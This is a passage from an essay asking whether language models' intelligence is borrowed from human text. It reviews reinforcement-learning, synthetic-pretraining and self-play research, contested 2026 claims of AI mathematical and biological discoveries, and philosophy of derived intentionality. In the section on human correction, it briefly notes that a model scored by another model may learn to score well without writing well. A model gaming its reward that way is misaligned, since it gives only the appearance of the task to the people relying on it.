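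With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by bad reasoning. The researchers therefore read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them. They also found that the original model already gave a high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did increase the number of problems a model could solve. (Andrew Zhao, the first author of *Absolute Zero*, also worked on this study.)

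If these results hold generally, they support the borrowing reply. Reinforcement learning would select from solutions that pretraining made available, and new abilities would come from a teacher.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia disputed this in their 2025 paper *ProRL*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of problems, including logic puzzles, and took measures to keep its answers varied. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it was allowed. The improvement was greatest where the original model had been weakest. In some areas of mathematics, though, training brought little or no gain when the models were allowed many attempts. The starting model had also learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment does not show what reinforcement learning could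 do without another model's solutions to learn from.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, suggest that training could let a model solve problems it previously couldn't by improving its accuracy on individual steps, without teaching it anything entirely new. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, it gets them all right with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Raising the accuracy of each step to 70% raises this to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. To test the idea, they invented unfamiliar algebraic systems and trained models only on single operations. The models could then solve problems with several operations that they couldn't solve before, and their success closely tracked their accuracy on the separate steps.

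The disagreement is partly about how many failed attempts show that a problem is beyond a model. Wang and colleagues use 128. But at a success rate of 0.24%, the model would have about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Whether training created an ability or made a rare success common then depends on how many attempts the experimenters allowed.

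The borrowing reply does not depend on Yue and colleagues being right about this. Wang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning creates a new capability by combining steps reliably, but they accept that it may not add new knowledge. The models in all these studies were pretrained on human text, so even if they combine steps in new ways, the steps themselves may have come from that text. To find out, researchers have to change the pretraining.

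### Generated patterns before human text

Some of what models learn from text may have little to do with people. For example, a model can better predict the next word if it detects that a name has appeared before or infers the rule a list follows. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn such skills from patterns with no linguistic content.

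A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change together in steps, each based on its own state and its neighbours' states. Lee and colleagues used grids of 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states, and made a new rule for each sequence by giving a small neural network random weights. They then trained a language model to predict how the grids would develop. Because each sequence had a different rule, the model had to infer the rule from the sequence's earlier steps.

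The researchers first trained models on 164 million tokens of these grids, then pretrained them on ordinary text, code or mathematics. For comparison, they gave some models no first stage and started others on web text or on a formal language whose only rule is that every opening bracket must have a matching closing one. Starting with the grids lowered the models' perplexity, a measure of how uncertain they are about the next token, by up to 6% compared with no first stage. Even a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of human text, about ten times as many, helped less.

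The effect on reasoning was smaller. On a set of school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, the share solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a mixture of reasoning tasks, with four attempts at each, it rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. That gain was larger, but the models were small and their scores were low. After training on the grids, the models still learned from billions of tokens of human writing, up to 98 billion in the largest experiment.

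The experiment shows that models can learn some useful habits of prediction from data other than human text. Lee and colleagues found that most of the benefit lay in the network's attention layers, which relate one piece of a sequence to another. They hope developers will eventually pretrain models entirely on generated data and use a small amount of text to teach meaning, but they have not yet done this.

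### No human text at all

In 2024, Trieu Trinh and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University described AlphaGeometry in *Nature*. It solves olympiad geometry problems with a language model trained on no human text and a deduction program that applies geometry rules written by people. Many hard problems need an extra point or line that the question doesn't mention. For example, to prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, it helps to mark the midpoint of the base. The language model suggests these additions, and the deduction program tries to finish the proof.

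The researchers generated the training proofs as follows.

1. A program drew a random diagram.
2. The deduction program worked out everything that followed from it.
3. For each conclusion, the system traced back which parts of the diagram the proof had used.
4. If the proof used a point that the statement of the problem did not need, the system treated that point as an extra construction for the language model to learn.

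This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs. On 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaGeometry solved 25, while the average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. The deduction program solved 14 by itself, and 15 when GPT-4, a model pretrained on human text, suggested the constructions. For this task, training on generated proofs evidently worked better than training on human text. The successor, AlphaGeometry 2, solved 42 of the 50 geometry problems set at the olympiad from 2000 to 2024.

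People gave AlphaGeometry its rules of deduction, much as they gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, and they also translated the test problems into its formal language. But it learned which constructions to try without any human proofs. It is too narrow to be a counterexample to the origination claim. It cannot attempt a question about prime numbers, and the first version's formal language cannot express many olympiad geometry problems.

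In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) aimed for something much more general. They trained two networks, a generator and a learner, from random weights and without any outside data. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language, a computer runs them, and the learner predicts their output one byte at a time.

Cowsik and colleagues reward the generator for a program if learning from the program's output would change the learner's weights in line with the changes that earlier training has made. Programs that the learner has mastered get little reward because they no longer change its weights much. Random noise also gets little reward, because it changes the weights in no consistent direction. Rewarding difficult output would not work, because noise is as difficult as possible and the learner can learn nothing from it.

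After hundreds of rounds, the generator was writing programs that produced the Fibonacci numbers and other recognisable sequences. When the researchers drew 164 million programs at random from the same language, the only recognisable sequences they found were arithmetic, like the odd numbers.

They then tested the learner on real text, images, music, speech and DNA. Its prediction error fell with the amount of computation, *C*, roughly according to

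*L*(*C*) = *E* + *AC*^(−*α*),

where *L* is the error, *E* is the level that it approaches, and *A* and *α* are constants fitted to the results. If *α* were 0.1, for instance, ten times as much computation would remove about a fifth of the remaining gap between *L* and *E*. Training on randomly chosen programs produced much slower improvement. Sentences from artificial grammars prepared the model better for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

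The learner could also pick up some tasks from examples without further training. After enough examples, it reversed strings of characters with almost 100% accuracy, and it learned to add numbers. This is still far from general competence. The models had fewer than 25 million weights, and they could not have learned what words mean from their training. Human text also had a small indirect influence, because the researchers chose some training settings by checking how well the models predicted web text and DNA.

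Cowsik and colleagues distinguish patterns that appear in many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting, from facts about a particular world. They say that computation can supply the patterns but that the facts must come from interaction with that world. The weather models learned such facts without human text. If generated programs can supply general patterns and sensors can supply facts, it is not obvious what, if anything, must come from conscious writers. But nobody has combined the two sources in a broadly capable system.

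Artificial agents can also develop simple languages of their own instead of learning one from human text. In 2018 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel described simulated agents that had to guide one another to landmarks. The agents could send symbols with no assigned meaning, and the researchers rewarded them for succeeding as a group. The agents came to use particular symbols for particular landmarks, actions and agents, and combined them into short messages.

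Such codes can be very unlike human languages. Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found in 2019 that their agents gave the most common inputs the longest messages, whereas people tend to use short words for common things. The agents had no reason to save effort, and giving them a preference for shorter messages corrected the pattern. These experiments show that agents can develop useful signals without human examples, but the signals serve one small task. No such group of agents has produced anything like a body of writing from which a later model could learn science.

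| Experiment | Human writing used for training | What the result can do |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining, then questions | Solve problems in mathematics, programming and science |
| Absolute Zero | Pretraining text only, apart from one trivial program | Solve problems in programming and mathematics |
| Cellular automata first | Up to 98 billion tokens, after the grids | Predict text slightly better than similar small models |
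| AlphaGeometry | None | Solve geometry problems in a formal language |
| Self-play pretraining | None, though text influenced some settings | Predict simple patterns and learn short tasks from examples |
| Signalling agents | None | Coordinate on one simulated task |

### Imitators that beat their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show in *Transcendence* that a model can outperform everyone whose work it learned from without having found any skill of its own. They trained a language model on records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. Unlike AlphaZero, it learned only by predicting the moves people had played.

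This happens because players make different mistakes. Suppose that players in some position choose the best move 40% of the time and each of four worse moves 15% of the time. A model that copies these frequencies exactly will choose the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always picks the most common move will choose it every time, even if no player in the data does so more than 40% of the time.

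A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable option. To apply a temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay the same. If the best move has a probability of 0.4 and four others have 0.15 each, then at *T* = 0.5 the best move has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the others together have 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, so the model chooses the best move 64% of the time. At *T* = 0.25 the figure is 93%, and it approaches 100% as *T* approaches zero.

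Zhang and colleagues prove that lowering the temperature can produce this effect and confirm it in experiments. The same idea explains why choosing a model's most common answer can improve its results. Guo and colleagues raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7% by taking the most common of 16 answers.

The imitator still depends on the players for its information about which move is best, even though no single player had all of it. If 45% of players fall for a tempting mistake and 40% find the best move, the same method makes the mistake every time. It can remove scattered errors, but it cannot correct an error that is more common than the best move.

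A model can therefore outperform every one of its sources while still borrowing from all of them. This also limits some methods that don't use human answers. *LongZero* mentions research that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. This can make the model more consistent, but it rewards a wrong answer whenever that answer is the most common one.

### What happens when models learn from their own output

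In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models deteriorate when each one is trained on the output of the last, which they called model collapse. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first had generated, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

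When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare words and facts disappear first. If a word makes up 1% of a text and the next model learns from a random sample of 100 words, there is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't contain it. The new model then doesn't learn the word, and later generations cannot recover it. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain far rarer words and facts. Models also introduce errors, which their successors learn as if they were true.

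This looks like good evidence that language models cannot do without people. But the deterioration was much milder when the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, found that models avoided collapse if developers added generated text to the original data instead of replacing it. In a simple mathematical version of the problem, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If all the earlier data remain, the error grows as

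1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + …,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times its original size.

Training in these experiments still depends on the original human text. AlphaZero, by contrast, could improve by training only on its own games, because the rules of chess added information from outside the network. Python provides this outside information for Absolute Zero. Model collapse shows that a learner needs correction from outside itself, but not necessarily from a person.

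For many tasks, though, developers have to rely on people for correction. A program can check a sum or a chess game, but not whether an apology is sincere or an essay is worth reading. Guo and colleagues say they could not build a dependable automatic check for tasks such as writing. If another model does the scoring, the model in training may learn to score well without writing well. For these tasks they used examples prepared with human help and only a short period of reinforcement learning. The need for human correction may explain why it has been so hard to train models with broad abilities without human text.

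### The missing experiment

The obvious next experiment would be to train a system from random weights, without human writing or demonstrations, and see whether it became competent across many kinds of problem. The system would need a varied environment, real or simulated, where it could act, measure the results and pursue goals. Engineers would then test it on problems unlike those it had practised.

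Engineers couldn't test a system trained without human text by asking it questions, because it would not know a human language. They could give it practical problems, as researchers do with crows. Alternatively, they could freeze the system's weights and train a separate translator between its internal states and English. The translator would learn from human text, so the engineers would have to check that the translator wasn't solving the problems itself. They could, for example, attach the same kind of translator to an untrained system and see how much worse that combination did.

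Success could be stronger evidence against the origination claim than failure would be for it. If the system became broadly intelligent and there were good reasons to think it unconscious, the claim would be false. If it failed, the reason might be too little computation, an environment that was too simple or a poor learning method. Repeated failures in rich environments would be better evidence for the claim if the same methods succeeded once human text was available. Even then, they would show only that the systems needed human text, not that its writers had to be conscious.

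David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued for relying less on human data in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They claim that developers have used up most of the best human data in important fields, and that imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people know. They imagine agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements such as a user's heart rate or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

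Silver and Sutton argue that a system that had learned only to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one that reasoned like people of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People got beyond these ideas by making predictions and testing them against the world. This bears on the borrowing reply because it implies that human text is partly a record of what earlier people learned from experience. Silver and Sutton see no reason why a machine could not learn from experience too. They do not discuss whether people had to be conscious to learn this way.

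Silver and Sutton's own example of progress began with human work. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which proves theorems in a formal language, started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated around 100 million more, which a formal checker verified. Silver and Sutton are recommending a way to go beyond human data, not testing whether a machine could have started without it.

Researchers have begun to build on the essay. In January 2026 *Fortune* reported that Silver had left DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence. Cowsik and colleagues cite the essay to support their hope that computation alone could keep a model improving. Their experiment comes closer than AlphaProof to the missing experiment because both networks start untrained, but its programs only produce sequences and do not give the learner an environment to act in. Their largest model is also tiny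 by current standards, with less than 1/26,000 as many weights as DeepSeek-V3-Base.

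## Results from language models that were not in their sources

The most broadly capable language models all learned from human text, but they are no longer limited to answers that the text contains. In 2026 they proved theorems that nobody had proved before, worked out games without being told the rules, and may have found an unknown enzyme system in viral DNA. Anyone who thinks the models only repeat their sources has to explain these results. It is hard to establish that a result is new, though, because nobody can read everything in a model's training data.

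### Open problems with a fixed budget

Claims that a language model has produced a new result have been wrong before. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing papers that contained the solutions, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems on a website, explained that he lists a problem as "open" when he doesn't know of a solution.

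Bloom later helped to build a stricter test with Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from the 652 unsolved problems on his site in August 2026. He looked for ones important enough that a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Mathematicians had already studied most of them a great deal, so an overlooked solution is much less likely than it was in 2025.

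To resolve a conjecture, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The checker holds its own copy of each conjecture, so a model cannot succeed by proving a similar but easier statement. The models worked without human guidance or internet access, though they could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

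A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra resolved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of those five solutions at more than $220,000, including all failed attempts. Most of the other conjectures had between two and five attempts each, 172 in total, and Astra resolved none of them.

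One of the three extra solutions settled a question that Erdős first asked in 1931. It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fraction is 1/2 for {1, 2, 4, 8} and 7/16 for {3, 5, 6, 7}, and the best construction people had found brought it down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that suitable large sets can make the fraction as small as you like.

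Astra is unlikely to have copied these proofs from its training data. According to Epoch AI's problem tracker, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the latest training cutoff of any model tested was June 2026, before any known solution. Astra also disproved one conjecture, about colouring networks, in all six of its attempts. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs use three distinct arguments, whereas a model copying an overlooked proof from its training data would probably have given the same argument each time.

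The proofs may still contain few new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everybody had missed. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes a spectrum of cases. At one end, a model reproduces a published solution; further along, it recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. Experts may need a long time to decide where a particular proof belongs on this spectrum.

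### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of those solutions came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. If each family settled one problem, the model solved about 9% of the evaluation's problems.

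About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A Lean proof rules out a faulty step, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and decide whether the result matters. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but stressed that this was not a validation of the results, as Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports.

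OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error in one had undermined all three, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Accounts differ on whether outside experts or the company's own audit found the error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and considered only seven relevant, and that just one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but worries about the ones without Lean proofs. So the release probably contains a great many new theorems, but nobody yet knows how many.

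Even when a proof is correct, readers can't tell from it how much the people at OpenAI contributed. The company said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompts, and quotes Sutherland's view that such claims are unverified until others can use the model. Epoch's experiment is much smaller, but it is better evidence on this point because Epoch published its procedure and let the models work alone.

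Epoch's experiment tests only whether a model can solve a problem, and finding a good problem may be harder. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model also posed some of the questions it answered, because those questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. If so, the model did some of the problem-finding that people did for Epoch's test. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this.

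### Games with unstated rules

Mathematicians have published a huge number of proofs, so proving a theorem is a familiar kind of task for a language model even when the theorem is new. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games, tests something less familiar. The games come without instructions, so a player has to try actions, see what changes, work out the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisation tested about 500 members of the public, and that people can solve all the games.

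One game, tu93, resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols, and nothing explains how they behave. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code. It first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

Astra's main scores come from runs without those tools, and they depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

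| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The benchmark also measures how many actions a player needs. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI had already reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that Sol did far better when it could retain its reasoning. These differences in setup matter for ranking models but not much for whether their intelligence is borrowed,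 because retained reasoning helps a model remember its own play without giving it information from people about how to win.

Hoel suspected that unfamiliar tasks were almost as hard for language models as they had ever been. Astra's results are evidence against that, at least for small, self-contained games. They are not conclusive, because some of the games are public and a developer could train a model on those or on imitations. ARC Prize also does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, since most real situations lack the games' fixed rules and definite goals.

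Schwitzgebel and Pober's point that a pretrained model's responses depend on texts and not on the world does not hold for Astra in these games. If the patrols had moved differently, Astra would have needed a different model of them to win. But its play presumably depends on human text too, because it worked out the game by writing programs that search for routes and track objects, and people have published programs like that for decades.

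### The disputed enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), compares the system to CRISPR, a bacterial system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 candidates, which led to a shortlist of 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme.

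Nobody knows what the system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. The result may not have been new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as one in his unpublished research. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude.

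The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre says he first identified the enzymes in 2022 and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts about them. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biologists had no access to those conversations.

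Both sides could be telling the truth. Mestre says his group had analysed data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Claude reportedly found by itself. Two groups looking for odd enzymes in the same data may well notice the same one, so the match is only weak evidence of copying.

The agents' records might not show whether Mestre's drafts contributed to the finding. They could show an agent examining the DNA and noticing the repeats, but a model that had learned from the drafts might do the same and just be more likely to look closely at the right gene. A better check would be to look for the drafts in the training data. Alternatively, Anthropic could repeat the search many times with a version of Claude trained before Mestre uploaded them. If that version found the system about as often, the drafts would probably not be the explanation, but if it found the system less often, the reason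 might just be that older models are less capable.

Mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge have made a similar complaint, alleging that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Such questions arise for commercial language models because they learn from text that outsiders cannot inspect, and because experts discuss unpublished work with them. These questions did not arise for AlphaZero, which generated all of its own training games.

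Mestre's drafts are also only a small part of what Claude might have borrowed. Anthropic notes that scientists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat in the DNA of certain bacteria. An agent that singles out repeats beside a strange gene has presumably learned from biologists' writing why such repeats are interesting. If Claude never saw the drafts, it may have found the pattern independently of Mestre, but its judgement that the pattern was worth reporting still came from biologists.

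### What "already implicit" could mean

Noah Millman wrote that whatever is new in a model's output was "already implicit in their programming and the data". In one sense this is true of every theorem, because theorems follow from axioms. The answer to Erdős's question about totals was implicit in the axioms of mathematics before he asked it. In principle, a simple program could find a proof by listing every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checking each one. But even if the proof were only 1,000 characters long, with 100 possible symbols for each character, it would be one of

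100¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

strings of that length, and no computer could check more than a negligible fraction of them. A mathematician's skill consists largely in finding the right argument without trying most of the wrong ones. If a theorem's being implicit in the axioms meant that its prover deserved no credit, no human mathematician would deserve any either.

Millman may mean instead that people had already written down the ideas and the model only put them together. Some results fit this description. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results by Astra. One showed that some groups, a kind of algebraic structure, are not sofic, which means roughly that simpler groups cannot approximate them. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Another result,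 about packing balls in high-dimensional spaces, relied on an argument from a 2016 paper by the mathematician Stephen Miller and a collaborator, which was presented as Astra's own. Miller accuses OpenAI of plagiarism.

His complaint about the missing credit looks justified, but Astra could still have contributed something. The two papers on groups had been available for years, and apparently no one had combined their ideas to settle the question. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Mathematicians also make much of their progress by combining published ideas. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies groups at Cambridge, argues that the papers show people were not stuck on the problem, so perhaps someone would soon have made the same connection. That would make Astra's achievement less remarkable, but anyone who made the connection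 later would still have needed intelligence.

Millman's claim fits the games and the enzyme less well. Unless OpenAI had trained Astra on tu93 or something very like it, how the patrols moved was not implicit in the model's programming or data, and Astra learned it by playing. The repeating pattern was in the data that Claude searched, but natural selection produced it, so a pattern can be implicit in data without coming from a conscious mind.

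We say that a person did the thinking even though their thoughts may depend completely on their brain and surroundings. So pointing out that everything a program does depends on its code, weights, input and perhaps some random numbers may not be enough to defend the claim. Millman also allows that seeing what is implicit might take more than human intelligence, so his claim is compatible with the models being highly intelligent.

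### An ability learned from people

The new results are a problem for critics who say that borrowed competence is not real intelligence. A model that only repeated its sources should not be able to disprove a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to settle since 1931. These critics can still point out that the models' intelligence is uneven, since Astra resolved only five of Epoch's 68 conjectures even with extra attempts. But those failures do not show that Astra only repeats what it has read, because most mathematicians could not resolve any of the conjectures either.

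Critics who accept that the intelligence is real and question only where it came from can also accept the new results. Astra learned from human writing what a proof is, and probably also which methods tend to work. Anything reinforcement learning added later built on that knowledge. If a model trained only on text written before 1931 disproved Erdős's conjecture, the disproof would be new, but the model would still have learned mathematics from mathematicians.

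## Derived intentionality and borrowed intelligence compared

The philosophical debate about borrowed meaning is much older than the one about borrowed intelligence. A map of Lima, the word "Lima" and a tourist's thought about Lima are all about the same city. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, which here doesn't mean doing things on purpose. The map is about Lima only because people drew it and use it as a map, so its intentionality is derived. If the tourist's thought is about Lima in its own right, it has original intentionality. Critics of language models often say that the models' words have only derived intentionality, and their intelligence might seem to be derived in the same way.

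### Searle's room and Haugeland's distinction

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that running a program cannot give a computer real understanding in *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980). He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person matches the characters by shape, follows the rules and passes out answers that a native speaker might have written, without understanding the questions or the answers. A computer running a program also manipulates symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that this alone cannot make it understand them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies two claims behind the argument: brains cause minds, and syntax (rules about the form of symbols) is not enough for semantics (what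 the symbols mean).

Searle thought an artificial system could have a mind, but only if it duplicated the causal powers that produce intentionality in brains. Running the right program would not be enough. He meant the argument to cover any computer simulation of a mind, so it applies to language models even though nobody wrote their rules by hand. In principle, someone in the room could do a model's multiplications on paper, though not within a human lifetime. Critics reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could become the whole system by memorising the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

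Searle called people's intentionality "intrinsic", meaning that it does not depend on an observer's interpretation. John Haugeland, in the 1981 collection *Mind Design*, called it "original", meaning that it does not come from the intentionality of something else. One term can apply where the other does not, although most writers treat them as equivalent. Suppose a signal in a frog's brain is about flies because signals like it helped the frog's ancestors to eat. The signal's meaning depends on history, but it did not come from anything that already had meaning.

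Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies the distinction to current language models. A thermometer that reads 22 °C seems to be about the temperature, but only because people built it and read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet thinks a language model's words are about things only in this way, because the model learns how words relate to other words and has no access to what they refer to. He says adding images has changed this little, since text tends to dominate the output. He does not deny that the models are competent, but he attributes their competence to pattern recognition, so on his view a system can be good at something without meaning anything by what it produces.

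### Dennett's vending machine

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Daniel Dennett (1988) accepted that machines have only derived intentionality and argued that the same is true of people. Nanay (2006) calls this a surprising strategy, because the more obvious way to treat people and computers alike is to deny that computers' intentionality is derived.

Dennett begins with an American vending machine that accepts quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a state that we could read as "quarter here now". If a metal slug puts it into the same state, it has made a mistake. Now suppose someone sends the machine to Panama. American mints made Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as quarters, and a standard machine of the time could not tell the two coins apart. If a soft-drink company installs the machine to collect quarter-balboas, the same state now means "quarter-balboa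 here now" and an American quarter counts as a slug, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

Dennett's next machine is much cleverer. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and you can survive until then only by hibernating in a capsule. You build a robot to carry the capsule around for four hundred years. It has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots carrying similar passengers. You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans, and some of them may go against your interests. If artefacts can only have derived intentionality, then this robot's intentionality is derived too, however well it plans. But Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* describes organisms as machines of much the same kind, which natural selection built in ways that preserved their genes. Dennett concludes that human intentionality derives from natural selection, which has no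 thoughts or foresight. On his view, a shopping list in the head is no more intrinsically about groceries than one on paper.

Dennett anticipates the obvious objection that natural selection has purposes only in a manner of speaking. In his later work, Searle puts such cases in a third category, as-if intentionality. We may say that a dry lawn is thirsty, but the lawn does not want anything. For Searle, evolution's purposes are like the lawn's thirst, and real meaning cannot come from them. Jerry Fodor, another of Dennett's opponents, argued similarly that natural selection has no mind, so it has no intentions for our thoughts to inherit.

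Fodor also thought that there is a fact about what a thought means, whatever it evolved to do. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse thinks "horse". Fodor argued that this thought is about horses because cows would not cause it unless horses did, while horses would cause it even if nobody ever mistook a cow for one. Dennett replied that this does not show why the thought is about horses rather than about horses and anything that looks like a horse. He accepts that there is sometimes no fact about which of two things a thought means.

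Dennett's conclusion depends partly on how he uses "derived". A map gets its meaning from the mapmaker's thoughts, which already mean something. If natural selection has no thoughts, then human thoughts got their meaning from a process that had no meaning of its own, and in Haugeland's terms their meaning would be "original". Dennett resists this because he regards the purposes we find in natural selection as no less real than our own. But Searle can also accept that an unconscious process produced creatures whose thoughts have original meaning. He and Dennett would still disagree about whether those creatures had to be conscious. Evolution also leaves open whether intelligence requires consciousness.

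Fred Dretske, whose work Dennett criticises, suggested to him that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, but only after learning from its environment, so that its internal states came to have functions that no designer had given them. Dennett objected that if learning can do this over one lifetime, natural selection can do it over the lifetime of a species. Trained networks, including language models, meet Dretske's condition better than most machines of the 1980s did, since engineers don't decide what each internal state will do. However, a language model's environment during pretraining consists almost entirely of text.

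### The view that original meaning comes from consciousness

The dispute about intentionality need not be a dispute about consciousness, but some philosophers connect the two by arguing that only conscious states have original intentionality. David Bourget defended this view in *Consciousness Is Underived Intentionality* (2010), where he also argued that every conscious state has original intentionality. Uriah Kriegel argued similarly in *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011) that intentionality begins with experience and that everything else that has it derives it from experience.

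Much of the view's appeal comes from problems with the alternatives. The width of a tree's rings varies with the weather, but the tree is not thinking about the weather, so a reliable connection is not enough for aboutness. A theory based on evolutionary function can explain why some states count as mistakes but may not settle what a state means. For instance, a frog will snap at a lead pellet, and its brain signal might mean "fly" or only "small dark moving thing". When you picture a horse, by contrast, it seems definite that you are thinking about a horse, and nobody has to interpret you. Dennett thinks this impression is mistaken.

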